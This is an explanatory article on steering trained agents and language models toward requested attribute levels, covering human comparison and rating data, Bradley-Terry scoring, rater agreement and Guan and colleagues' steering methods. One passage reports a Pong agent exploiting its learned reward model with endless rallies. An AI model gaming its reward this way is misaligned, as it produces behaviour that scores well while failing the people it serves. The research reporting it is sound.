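# Steering Trained Agents by Attribute Targets Learned from Human Judgments

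## What does it mean to steer an agent by attribute targets?

Steering by attribute targets means controlling a trained AI system while it runs by asking for a level of some quality, such as how softly a robot walks or how formal a letter sounds. The system then shifts its behaviour towards that level. The scale comes from a model trained beforehand to reproduce people's judgments of that quality in examples of the behaviour.

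*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a humanoid robot that has to move around a home at night. Its owner wants it to walk as naturally as it does by day, but more softly and with smaller steps, because people are asleep. A human helper would understand this without further explanation, but a robot that learned to walk by trial and error needs the request in a form that its training can use, and the two usual forms both convey it badly.

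### Why a formula or a verdict is not enough

This trial and error is called reinforcement learning. An agent, here the robot, acts step by step in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It chooses each action by a rule called its policy, which is now almost always a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of the rewards, called the return. The direct way to get a quiet walk, then, is to write a reward that is higher when the robot walks more quietly.

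Step size is fairly easy to specify, since a simulator can measure the distance between the feet. Softness and naturalness are harder. People can recognise a natural walk without being able to write down what makes it natural. Guan and colleagues point to a standard simulated humanoid whose designers built the reward from explicit quantities such as speed and control force. An agent that maximises this reward runs at the specified speed, but its gait looks unnatural. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) expect the same problem with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where a simple reward formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied.

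Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked them only to pick the better one. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that learns to give higher total rewards to the clips people prefer. They then trained the policy against the reward model instead of a hand-written formula. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula.

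This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT and describes its three steps for language models: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

RLHF can handle tacit qualities, but the verdict "A is better than B" is a poor way to convey the owner's request because it carries only one bit and gives no reason. A may have been softer or taken shorter steps, or B may have stumbled, and it takes many verdicts to separate these explanations. On a simulated walker, a preference-learning baseline run by Guan and colleagues needed about 85 labels on average to reach a requested gait. The resulting reward model also captures only one preference. If the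 owner wants long, brisk strides again in the morning, the model has no step-size input to increase.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with language models. Lambert notes that raters on average like longer, more complete answers, so RLHF tends to make models wordier, although not every user wants that. A user can type "keep it short", and a current model will usually comply. But training built in the average rater's preference for length as a fixed tendency, without a setting to adjust it.

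### Asking for a level

The owner's request names two qualities and a direction for each, and attribute steering builds its controls from qualities and directions like these. An attribute is a nameable quality that a behaviour or text can show more or less strongly. A trajectory is a recorded stretch of behaviour, such as a few seconds of walking. Formally, it is the sequence of states the agent passed through, usually with the actions it took. An attribute model takes a trajectory τ and returns a list of scores z(τ), one for each attribute. The walk would get one score for softness and another for step size.

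The attribute target v is the list of numbers the user asks for. Suppose softness and step size are both scored from 0 to 1, and the user sets them to 0.8 and 0.3. If the robot's walk scores 0.7 and 0.5, it misses by 0.1 on softness and 0.2 on step size. The steering error, ‖z(τ) − v‖, is the distance between the attribute model's scores z(τ) and the target v. In this example, the straight-line distance is about 0.22.

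A target sets the level of an attribute, while a preference weight sets only how much the attribute counts. If softness is weighted five times as heavily as speed, the robot may well hardly move, because standing still scores very high on softness. With a softness target of 0.8, the robot aims for that level rather than for as much softness as possible.

An ordinary policy gives the probability of each action a in a state s, written π(a | s). An attribute-conditioned policy also takes the targets v as input, written π(a | s, v), so one trained network can produce many gaits, and the user changes the gait by changing v. The notation extends easily to text, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the trajectory is the finished answer. Instead of starting from scratch, developers of language models usually fine-tune, which means they take a model that already works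 and train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

### Three stages

Systems that steer this way share three stages. People judge examples of behaviour for each attribute. A model learns from those judgments to score the attribute in examples that nobody has judged. Developers then train or adjust a policy until its behaviour gets the scores that users request.

For the night-time robot, annotators might watch pairs of walking clips and say which walk is softer, then compare the same pairs by step size. Christiano and colleagues collected similar comparisons, but they asked which clip was better rather than which showed more of an attribute. Asking about an attribute keeps the annotator's taste out of the answer, because someone who enjoys a heavy tread can still say which of two walks is softer.

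A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could rate, so a trained attribute model rates it instead. Systems differ most in the last stage, which is making the policy follow the scores. Guan and colleagues' relative behavioural attributes, the later AlignDiff for simulated robots, and SteerLM for language models each use a different method.

The people who steer an agent are usually not the ones whose judgments defined its attributes. Guan (2023), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, a plain-language summary that shares the paper's title, distinguishes agent builders, who supply the labelled examples once, from end users, who afterwards only ask for more or less of an attribute. This makes the labelling practical because every later user draws on the same judgments, but it also leaves users with a scale they had no part in making.

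### Where the idea came from

The first two stages come from computer vision. Around 2010, systems that described images by their attributes mostly used yes-or-no labels, such as whether a person is smiling or a scene is natural. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, observed that many faces are neither clearly smiling nor clearly not, and that people agree more readily on which of two people smiles more than on how strongly either smiles. They therefore collected orderings and learned one ranking function per attribute, r(x) = w·x, where x is a list of image features and w a list of learned weights. Training looked for weights that gave image i a higher value than image j wherever people had ranked i above j. The output is a real number, so the function can place a new image on the scale. Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman (2012) used such scales for image search, where users narrow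 the results by stating how the picture they have in mind differs from the examples on the screen. All of this work describes or selects existing images. Guan and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour, where an attribute may not be visible in any single frame. Softness of movement, for example, shows only over several steps.

The third stage, a generator that takes the desired property as an input, developed separately and in two fields. For text, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text with a control code in front of each sequence. The codes named the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, a horror forum or product reviews, and the same opening words led to an encyclopaedia article or a ghost story depending on the code. The codes came with the data, so nobody had to rate the texts, but they could only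 mark distinctions that websites happen to record. The closest of these to a graded attribute was the star rating on a review.

For agents, the input was the return, or total reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries to get as much reward as it can. Schmidhuber proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) to give the agent the desired amount as a command instead. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) put this into practice in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their method takes a recorded episode and treats the total reward earned over its duration as the command the agent had been following. Every episode, even a poor one, then becomes a correct example of following some command, so the policy can learn by imitation.

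*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method with the type of network that underlies language models. The model reads a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", meaning the reward still to come, and predicts the next action. At run time the user supplies the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. Chen and colleagues compared this with controllable text generation, noting that the codes used to control text mostly stay constant, while the return-to-go changes at every step.

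Conditioning on attributes is a small step from conditioning on returns, since a return and a softness score are both single numbers that summarise a trajectory. According to *DT-JEPA* (2026), *Generalized Decision Transformer* had already widened the input from returns to future states and other statistics of a trajectory by 2022.

### Three places where a request can go wrong

Someone who wants an agent to walk quietly down a corridor at night has to express that wish as a target number, and a measurement relates the number to the agent's footsteps. The request can fail at any link between the wish, the number, the measurement and the footsteps.

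The number may not match what the user means, a problem called the mismatch of meaning below. The owner says "softly" and means "without waking anyone", but the annotators who made the scale may have judged softness by how the walk looked. Even if they agreed perfectly on the word, the number alone would be hard to interpret. A scale learned only from orderings fixes which of two walks is softer, but one could stretch or squeeze it without contradicting any judgment. Guan and colleagues give the example of a target with softness −1.5 and step size 2.0, and no owner could know beforehand what −1.5 sounds like. Users of their system never type such a number. They ask for more or less, and a search procedure finds the value.

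The measured behaviour may also differ from the requested number. This is a failure of control, which is what steering error measures. Policies conditioned on a return provide a clean test, because a program computes the return exactly and its meaning is not in dispute. Early results looked good. Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and achieved return for an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Chen and colleagues reported high correlations on every task and an almost perfect match on some, including the simulated runner HalfCheetah. A correlation is weaker evidence than a match, because an agent that always delivers half of the requested return also has a correlation of 1.

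In the same work, however, some of Srivastava and colleagues' agents did not produce very low returns on command, which is unsurprising because the training procedure kept only the best episodes. They also found that placing the command next to the other inputs gave very inconsistent results. Training became more reliable once they chose network designs that made the command difficult to ignore.

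Later tests support these warnings. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) report that the requested return hardly influences the original Decision Transformer's actions because the network gives that input very little weight. They proposed a design that attends to the return separately. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran several variants, including Tanaka and colleagues', 30 times at each requested return. They found a significant gap between the requested and achieved returns throughout, and almost no response to the request on HalfCheetah.

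That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect match reported in 2021 on the same simulated body. The data may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues made their plots with models trained on an agent's practice log, which covers a wide range of skill, and a policy can hardly learn to tell requests apart if its examples are all alike. To address the mismatch, Yang and Zhang add a penalty during training whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. They report that results match requests much more closely with the penalty, though by itself it only enforces that asking for more yields no less, not that a request for 300 yields 300.

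Finally, what people perceive may not match the measurement. Guan and colleagues measured softness by the speed at which the robot's feet moved and landed. Simulated users gave feedback on that basis, and a trial succeeded when the behaviour came close enough to the target on such measures. Foot speed is a sensible proxy, but the experiments show control over foot speed and did not test whether people would hear softer steps. Torque, the turning force at a joint, is an extreme case. A controller could hit every setting on a torque scale without a viewer noticing any change. The standard simulated robotics tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

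Learned scorers add to the risk of this mismatch of perception, because a policy trained against a scorer may drift towards behaviour that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endlessly repeated rallies that the reward model rated highly. An attribute model can fail in the same way at the far end of a softness scale. Steering error will not reveal the failure, because the faulty model is used to measure that error, so someone has to show people the steered behaviour and collect new judgments.

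## How do human judgments become numbers that a model can aim at?

Someone who watches the night-time robot gets an impression of how softly it walks, but not a number. To get a number, developers can show people two clips and ask which walk is softer, or show one clip and ask for a rating, for instance from 0 to 4. Teams working on simulated robots have mostly used comparisons, while teams working on language models have used both. The choice affects what a target such as "softness 0.8" later means.

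### Comparing two examples on one attribute

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for collecting human judgments of agents' behaviour. In one of its formats, attribute feedback, an annotator watches two short clips of the same simulated robot and answers "left", "equal" or "right" for each attribute on a list. The software stores an answer as (1, 0) if the left clip shows more of the attribute, (0, 1) if the right clip does, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equal. The attributes for a two-legged walker are speed, stride, torso height, a preference for leading with the left leg, and humanness (how closely the movement resembles a person's). Each pair of clips therefore gives five answers instead of the single answer collected in ordinary RLHF. The walker dataset holds 4,000 such pairs. For *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowd workers the same kind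 of question about three simulated robots.

To turn the answers into scores, both teams use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, and apply it to each attribute separately. It assumes that every clip τ has a score zᵢ(τ) on attribute i. The probability that a rater picks clip A over clip B on that attribute is then

Pᵢ(A ≻ B) = exp(zᵢ(A)) / [exp(zᵢ(A)) + exp(zᵢ(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)])).

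Suppose A scores 1.2 on softness and B scores 0.4. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) about 1.49, the probability that a rater calls A softer is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 69%.

The scores are unknown at the start, so a network learns them from the raters' answers. When a rater picks a clip, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that choice. If clip A has a score of 1.2 and clip B has 0.4, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. For an answer of "equal", the penalty is the average of the two, which is 0.77 here. That average is lowest when both clips have the same score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all pairs and attributes.

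Comparisons determine the order of the clips and the spacing between their scores, but not the absolute level of the scores. If we add 10 to every softness score, A has 11.2 and B has 10.4, but the difference is still 0.8 and the predicted probability is still 69%. The same holds for every other pair, so no set of comparisons can distinguish the old scores from the new ones. A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and a negative score does not mean that a walk is hard. Doubling every original score does change the predictions. A and B would have 2.4 and 0.8, and the probability would rise to 83%.

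The spacing between scores measures how reliably people tell two clips apart, not how much softer one is. A gap of 0.8 fits equally well whether everyone hesitates and leans towards A, or 69% of people firmly hear A as softer and 31% firmly hear B as softer. If every rater picks A every time, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Guan and colleagues cut off the scores of whole clips at −20 and 20 to keep the computation stable.

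In practice, many pairs get only one answer, which shows which option was preferred but not how often people would prefer it. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that in ordinary RLHF the model must then infer the strength of a preference from how it generalises between comparisons. Its method adds evidence of strength, such as how long an annotator took to answer. It uses only the relative order of these signals within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, so that it doesn't mistake slow reading for indecision.

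### What a scale from 0 to 1 means

Users can hardly work with a raw score of −1.5, so Yuan and colleagues rescale each attribute:

scaled score = (z − z_min) / (z_max − z_min).

Rescaling the scores gives the weakest clip in a collection 0 and the strongest 1. If the raw softness scores run from −2.8 to 2.2, A's score of 1.2 becomes 0.8 and B's score of 0.4 becomes 0.64. This removes the arbitrary constant, since adding 10 to every raw score doesn't change the rescaled scores. It also shows users the limits of the collection, because 1 is the softest walk in it.

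The rescaled number still does not measure softness in any absolute sense, because the endpoints depend entirely on which clips are in the collection. A walk at 0.8 is not 80% as soft as possible or twice as soft as a walk at 0.4, and 0.5 need not be the typical walk. If someone adds a clip with a raw score of 7.2, the range doubles and A drops from 0.8 to 0.4, although its footsteps have not changed. A single odd or badly scored clip can cause this shift.

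Rescaling also creates a difficulty for leg preference, the two-sided attribute in the walker's list. A value of 0 should mean a strong lead by the right leg and 1 a strong lead by the left, so a user would expect a balanced gait at 0.5. Rescaling puts it there only if the most extreme left-leading and right-leading clips are equally far from balance. Settings also can't be safely compared across attributes, because speed 0.7 and softness 0.7 are each 70% of the way along unrelated ranges.

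### Rating one example on a scale

Ratings are meant to provide the absolute level that comparisons lack. The best-known collections for language models come from the chip company NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected ratings for 37,120 answers written by a language model, with each answer rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall judgment. Correctness means that an answer contains the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means that it is clear and consistent. Complexity is low if anyone with basic language skills could have written the answer and high if only an expert could have. Verbosity is the amount of detail.

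About 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Their guidelines defined every level of every attribute. They rated each answer independently of the others, which also saves labour. Comparing every pair among ten answers to a question takes 45 comparisons, while rating them takes ten ratings.

The attribute model for such data is a regression network that outputs one number per attribute. Training reduces the squared difference between each number and the human rating. If an annotator gave verbosity 3 and the network predicts 2.4, the penalty is 0.36. Adding 10 to every prediction would now make them all wrong.

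This is an advantage for text, because raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so no comparison connects an answer about cooking with an answer about tax law. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the free constant can then differ from prompt to prompt, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 2 on another. A verbosity target on such a scale would mean a different, arbitrary amount of detail for each question. Comparing answers to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons also produce better reward models, though its experiment used an existing reward model in place of human annotators.

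Ratings from different people are comparable only if the raters agree on what each level means. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) comes with a set of human ratings of simulated robots in which each annotator used a personal scale, so comparing raw ratings across people may be inappropriate, according to the documentation. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues changed the procedure so that annotators rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other. An annotator who has just given one answer a 3 is less likely to give a much worse answer a 3 as well, so the ratings gain some of the benefit of a comparison.

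*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares ratings with direct preferences, using HelpSteer2 annotators who rated both answers and then said which they preferred and how strongly. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlates with the stated preference at 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-step scale. Some of this agreement must be chance, since annotators could not answer "equal" and three random choices would all match a quarter of the time, but 45.5% is well above that.

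The same team trained reward models on each kind of data and found almost no difference. On a benchmark that tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, the best model trained only on ratings reached 93.0% and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7%. Attribute targets also need the scores themselves to be accurate, but the benchmark checks only their order, so it could not have shown an advantage there.

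### How far raters agree

HelpSteer had one annotator per answer, so there was no way to measure agreement. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used at least three annotators per answer and added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. About 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 answers in the final dataset. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The version used for HelpSteer2 weights disagreements by their square, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

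| Attribute | Agreement at first, HelpSteer2 | Agreement in final data, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

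Some of the improvement came from clearer guidelines, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation, but a good deal came from selection. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed best, removed annotators who often differed from the others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were still too far apart. Altogether, they excluded roughly half of all annotations. The raw preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest answers and discarding the widest disagreements raised it to 0.843, and excluding pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878, with no new annotation.

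Agreement is lowest on coherence, complexity and verbosity, and users are likely to want to adjust the last two. Kappa understates the agreement on coherence because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. When most items deserve the same rating, raters often agree by chance, and kappa counts only agreement beyond chance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports the same effect for a measure of faithfulness to sources, where judges agreed 84.3% of the time but kappa was comparatively low because 86% of the answers got the top label. Such skewed ratings are still a problem for control, because they give a model few examples of the other levels to learn from.

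### Attributes that move together

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.943. An answer's correctness rating predicts its helpfulness rating with a typical error of about 0.4 points, less than half a step on the scale. The five rated attributes therefore do not provide five independent controls.

A policy trained on examples in which two scores nearly always match can fit them by following the first score, the second, or their average, and the training data doesn't favor any of these. If a user then sets one attribute to 4 and the other to 1, the result depends on which solution training happened to find. The attribute model has also seen few answers that are helpful but wrong, so the measured steering error may be unreliable for that combination. Verbosity is easier to separate from helpfulness. The correlation between them fell from 0.256 in HelpSteer to 0.060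 in HelpSteer2, which means the newer data contains many long unhelpful answers and short helpful ones.

How developers can handle a correlation between attributes depends on its source. Correctness and helpfulness go together outside the data too, because a wrong answer is seldom useful, and few users will want to separate them. Other correlations come from the choice of examples, and developers can weaken these by adding unusual examples. Wang and colleagues drew the HelpSteer2 answers from several generations of models and generated some with randomly chosen attribute settings to vary the style.

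Some correlations are built into the instructions. Uni-RLHF and AlignDiff both define stride as the greatest distance between the robot's feet, but their guidelines also tell annotators to mark a robot as weaker on stride if it falls, shakes or stands unsteadily. The definition of humanness contains the same clause, so a clip with a fall is marked weaker on both attributes, however far apart the feet were. An attribute model trained on these labels will learn to score stride partly by whether the robot stays upright, and a user who asks for longer steps will also be asking for a little more humanness. More data of this kind would reinforce the link. Rewriting the definition or recording falls as a separate attribute would fix the problem.

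Annotators' judgments of one attribute may also affect their ratings of the others, because the same person rates all five HelpSteer attributes in one sitting. A bad impression of an answer's facts could easily lower its rating for clarity. The published correlations cannot separate this effect from a real connection between the attributes. Giving each attribute to a different group of raters would show how large the effect is, but would cost several times as much.

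### Who chooses the attributes

In all these datasets, researchers wrote the list of attributes. Wang and colleagues chose the HelpSteer attributes partly in reaction to Open Assistant, an earlier dataset in which volunteers rated quality, creativity and humour. They argued that creativity and humour help with stories but not with tasks such as sorting texts into categories, and may do harm in formal business settings. Consistent with this, humour correlates at −0.10 with quality in Open Assistant, whereas the four specific HelpSteer attributes together account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. But this argument concerns what makes an answer good on average, while someone who wants to control humour wants to do so when humour is welcome. Its low correlation with overall quality even makes it easier to adjust separately.

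As an exception, Guan and colleagues let end users supply the labels themselves when they need a concept that the builders did not include. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA project, takes the attributes from the annotators' own words. It started with comments that more than 7,000 people wrote on pairs of answers. A language model extracted the principles behind each comment, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition", and marked yes or no for whether the answer met them. It had to cite the passage in the comment that supported each principle. The team kept only principles similar to something every other annotator of the same answer had raised, which reduced the total from 1.2 million to about 100,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings.

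That gives a far longer list than five, but without a rating scale. Wang and colleagues chose yes or no because people calibrate five-point scales differently, and because it is even harder to agree on the border between "concise" and "very concise". They also removed the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partially, since "partially" could mean 10% or 90%. A model trained on such data can check whether an answer is concise, but the data lacks the human labels for how concise it is that an attribute target needs.

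HelpSteer2's direct successor also moved away from graded attributes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40,476 samples from over 6,400 annotators, who gave one overall preference from −3 to 3 instead of five ratings. The dataset is larger and broader than HelpSteer2, covering science, programming and 13 natural languages besides general questions in English. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) still describes HelpSteer2 as "one of the few available datasets" with high-quality human labels on several attributes.

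### When raters disagree

Most of these teams treat disagreement as noise. If four annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, the −3 is dropped as an outlier, and the pair is then discarded because the other three answers still span four points. Pairs whose answers average roughly zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, are also left out of training, and they make up 22% of the total. Treating disagreement as noise makes sense for correctness, where at least one annotator has probably made a mistake, but two people can disagree about humour or softness without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the HelpSteer2 paper that differences can come from personal preference, and in HelpSteer3-Preference they give excessive subjectivity as one reason for removing a sample. The resulting scale describes the cases on which people agree, though a user's request may well concern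 cases on which they don't.

Raters' judgments can also differ by employer. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one contractor mostly rated one of the two answers "better", while those from a second contractor, who handled the non-English texts, stayed close to the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor trained its staff to give firmer judgments, though easier prompts could also explain the pattern. A model that learns strength of preference from these ratings may partly learn which company employed the rater.

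Yuan and colleagues compare crowd workers' labels with experts' and discard the labels of workers whose agreement falls below a threshold. In a driving task with written rules about collisions, speed and lanes, this filter and worked examples together brought agreement with the experts to 98%. Such a filter suits rules that have a right answer, but for humanness it would select annotators who share the researchers' view of human movement. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a more lenient check, in which experts rate each item three times and an ordinary annotator's rating counts as accurate if it falls within the experts' range.

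### When a model replaces the raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers use a model judge, a language model that scores the examples instead. In 2023 Wang and colleagues decided against this for HelpSteer because nobody had properly established the biases of GPT-4, then the usual judge, and because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. In HelpSteer3-Preference they add that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. An attribute model trained on a model judge's scores learns such biases and passes them on to the policy. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* found that a small reward model trained on 20,000 human-rated samples from HelpSteer2 outperformed one trained on 240,000 samples with GPT labels. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers,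 so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares human and model judgments more directly. Three people and several model judges rated pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 5, indicating which answer they preferred given an attribute of the user. The human ratings averaged 3.18, close to the neutral midpoint, while those from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, averaged 4.02. Developers could easily subtract an offset like this. A more serious problem is that Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.376 with the human ones, so it often put the examples in a different order, which rescaling can't fix. Stronger judges may well do better, but developers can find out only by collecting human ratings of the same examples.

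Agreement between judges is no substitute for that check. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* had four different models label 2,400 answers, and they agreed substantially on correctness and completeness, which shows that the labels do not depend much on which model produced them. But models trained on similar text could still make the same mistakes, and labels for a quality such as softness or humour, which exists only in people's perception, can only be checked against human judgments.

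In RLBFF, by contrast, people judge the answers and a model only converts their comments into labels. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 conversions, and the majority agreed with the model in 88.9% of cases. The volunteers agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.447, so even what a written comment implied was not always clear.

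## How is a reinforcement-learning agent trained to hit attribute targets?

An attribute model can score a walk only once it is over, but the robot has to choose its next movement many times a second during the walk. Training therefore needs a signal that links single actions to the attribute level the user asked for. In 2022, Guan and colleagues proposed two ways of building one. Their global method rewards the agent for approaching a list of target scores, and their local method rewards small changes to a behaviour that the user has just watched.

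### A reward for coming close to the target

The global method starts with an attribute model, fitted to ordered clips with the Bradley-Terry formula. The model scores each state in a clip and adds up the scores, so it can handle clips of different lengths. A single state doesn't show how shaky an arm movement is, so for a simulated arm Guan and colleagues joined five consecutive states into one.

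A separate reward network, r(s | v), takes the current state s and the targets v as input. Training it requires no further human labels. The program draws three clips at random and treats one clip's scores as the target. It uses the attribute model to find which of the other two clips is closer to that target, and the reward network learns to give the closer clip a higher total reward. If the two distances are almost equal, the program records no preference.

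Suppose the target is 0.7 for softness and 0.2 for step size. A walk that scores (0.6, 0.3) misses both by 0.1, so its distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. A walk that scores (0.9, 0.2) matches the step size but overshoots softness by 0.2, so its distance is 0.20. The first walk should therefore get the higher reward, although it is less soft. If the user asks for (0.95, 0.2) instead, the distances become 0.36 and 0.05, and the second walk should get the higher reward. This network therefore has to learn a different ranking of walks for every target, unlike an ordinary preference-trained reward, which has one fixed ranking.

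The distance gives a one-point difference in softness the same weight as a one-point difference in step size, although raw Bradley-Terry scores for the two attributes have no common unit. If step-size scores in a collection ranged from −20 to 20 and softness scores only from −2 to 2, nearly every comparison would depend mainly on step size. Rescaling both to the same range reduces this problem.

Guan and colleagues considered two simpler designs. The first would reward the agent only at the end of an episode, based on how close its scores came to the target, but a single reward per episode is usually hard to learn from. The second, which most later systems use, would train an attribute-conditioned policy directly on the scored clips, without a reward. They chose to learn a reward because methods other than reinforcement learning can optimise it too, and because earlier experiments suggested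 that learning a reward first is more robust.

A binary search turns users' requests for more or less of an attribute into a target. The search starts from the lowest and highest scores in the collection and shows the behaviour for the midpoint. If softness runs from 0 to 10, the user first sees a walk aimed at 5. If the user asks for "softer", the next target is 7.5, and if they then ask for "less soft", it is 6.25.

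### Editing a behaviour the user has just seen

The global reward network takes one target per attribute, so its list of attributes is fixed once training starts. The local method uses no scores or targets. Its reward takes as input the clip on the screen, the attribute to change and the direction of the change. The reward should be highest for a clip that differs from the one on the screen noticeably but minimally in that attribute, and as little as possible in everything else.

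The reward network trains on pairs of clips, such as a walk and the same walk edited to be slightly softer. It learns to rate the edited clip above randomly drawn clips, most of which differ from the original too much, too little or in the wrong way. It handles one attribute at a time, so adding another doesn't lengthen its input.

Such pairs are harder to collect than the global method's data, which can be any varied set of clips. The builder has to find clips that differ in just one respect and decide how large a "noticeable" change is, which is fairly subjective. Because each edit is small, the user also needs many of them to reach something very different from the first clip.

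### A handful of answers instead of a hundred

Guan and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated domains with nine attributes:

- a two-legged walker (step size and softness)
- an arm lifting an object (speed and instability)
- a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind)
- a snake (width of its bends, compression and speed)

The evaluation used 20 targets per domain, none of which appeared in the training clips. A trial succeeded if the behaviour came within a set tolerance of the target in 500 rounds of feedback or fewer. The tolerance splits each attribute's range into roughly five to ten bands. The baseline was ordinary preference learning. The table gives the success rate and the average number of rounds in successful trials.

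| Domain | Global method | Local method | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100%, 3.8 rounds | 95%, 5.5 rounds | 100%, 84.6 rounds |
| Lane change | 95%, 4.0 rounds | 70%, 7.1 rounds | 100%, 162.3 rounds |
| Arm | 100%, 2.8 rounds | 70%, 12.2 rounds | 60%, 159.5 rounds |
| Snake | 85%, 4.2 rounds | 55%, 6.5 rounds | 5%, no average given |

On the walker and the car, preference learning also reached every target, so the attribute methods saved effort but did not reach more behaviours. The saving is about what binary search should give, since finding one band in ten takes three or four halvings. It does not account for the labelling done beforehand, about 200 clips for a pair of attributes.

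Guan and colleagues used scripted measures instead of people to give feedback and determine which trials succeeded. The trials also involved no reinforcement learning. For preference learning, the researchers sampled many runs from the policies that had produced the dataset and showed the run with the highest reward. Their released code does the same for the attribute methods. The results therefore measure how well a reward selects a suitable behaviour from many existing runs. An agent that had to learn the behaviour from the reward might do worse.

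Precision was also limited. When Guan and colleagues made the bands five to ten times narrower, the global method's success rate fell to between 55% and 80%, and the local method's to between 25% and 45%. Preference learning succeeded at most 35% of the time.

### Stuck near the extremes

Both methods failed more often when the target was close to the end of a scale. In one walker trial, the search raised the step-size target from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps didn't get longer. Binary search relies on the behaviour responding to each change, so it could make no more progress. In the driving domain, the global method could not increase the distance to the car behind once the steering was very gentle. The local method sometimes returned the same clip, for example when the user wanted a softer walk and the robot was already taking very long steps.

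To find the cause, Guan and colleagues plotted the attribute model's scores against the scripted measures. The scores and measures rose together even at the extremes, so the researchers attributed the problem to the reward network. That seems plausible, because the attribute model learns one ordering per attribute while the reward network has to learn one for every possible target. But they considered only the two networks as possible causes. If the sampled runs contained few soft walks with long steps, there would have been little to select even with a perfect reward.

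In both cases, the system's reachable range, the span of levels it could produce, was narrower than the range of levels it accepted as requests.

### Planning towards a target

A reward only scores behaviour, so a method is still needed to find behaviour that scores highly. Dong and colleagues object that relying on a reward means fine-tuning or retraining the agent whenever the user's wishes change. They also argue that rewarding single steps is short-sighted, since an attribute such as humanness belongs to a whole movement. Their system, AlignDiff, uses only recorded behaviour to train one planner in advance for all targets.

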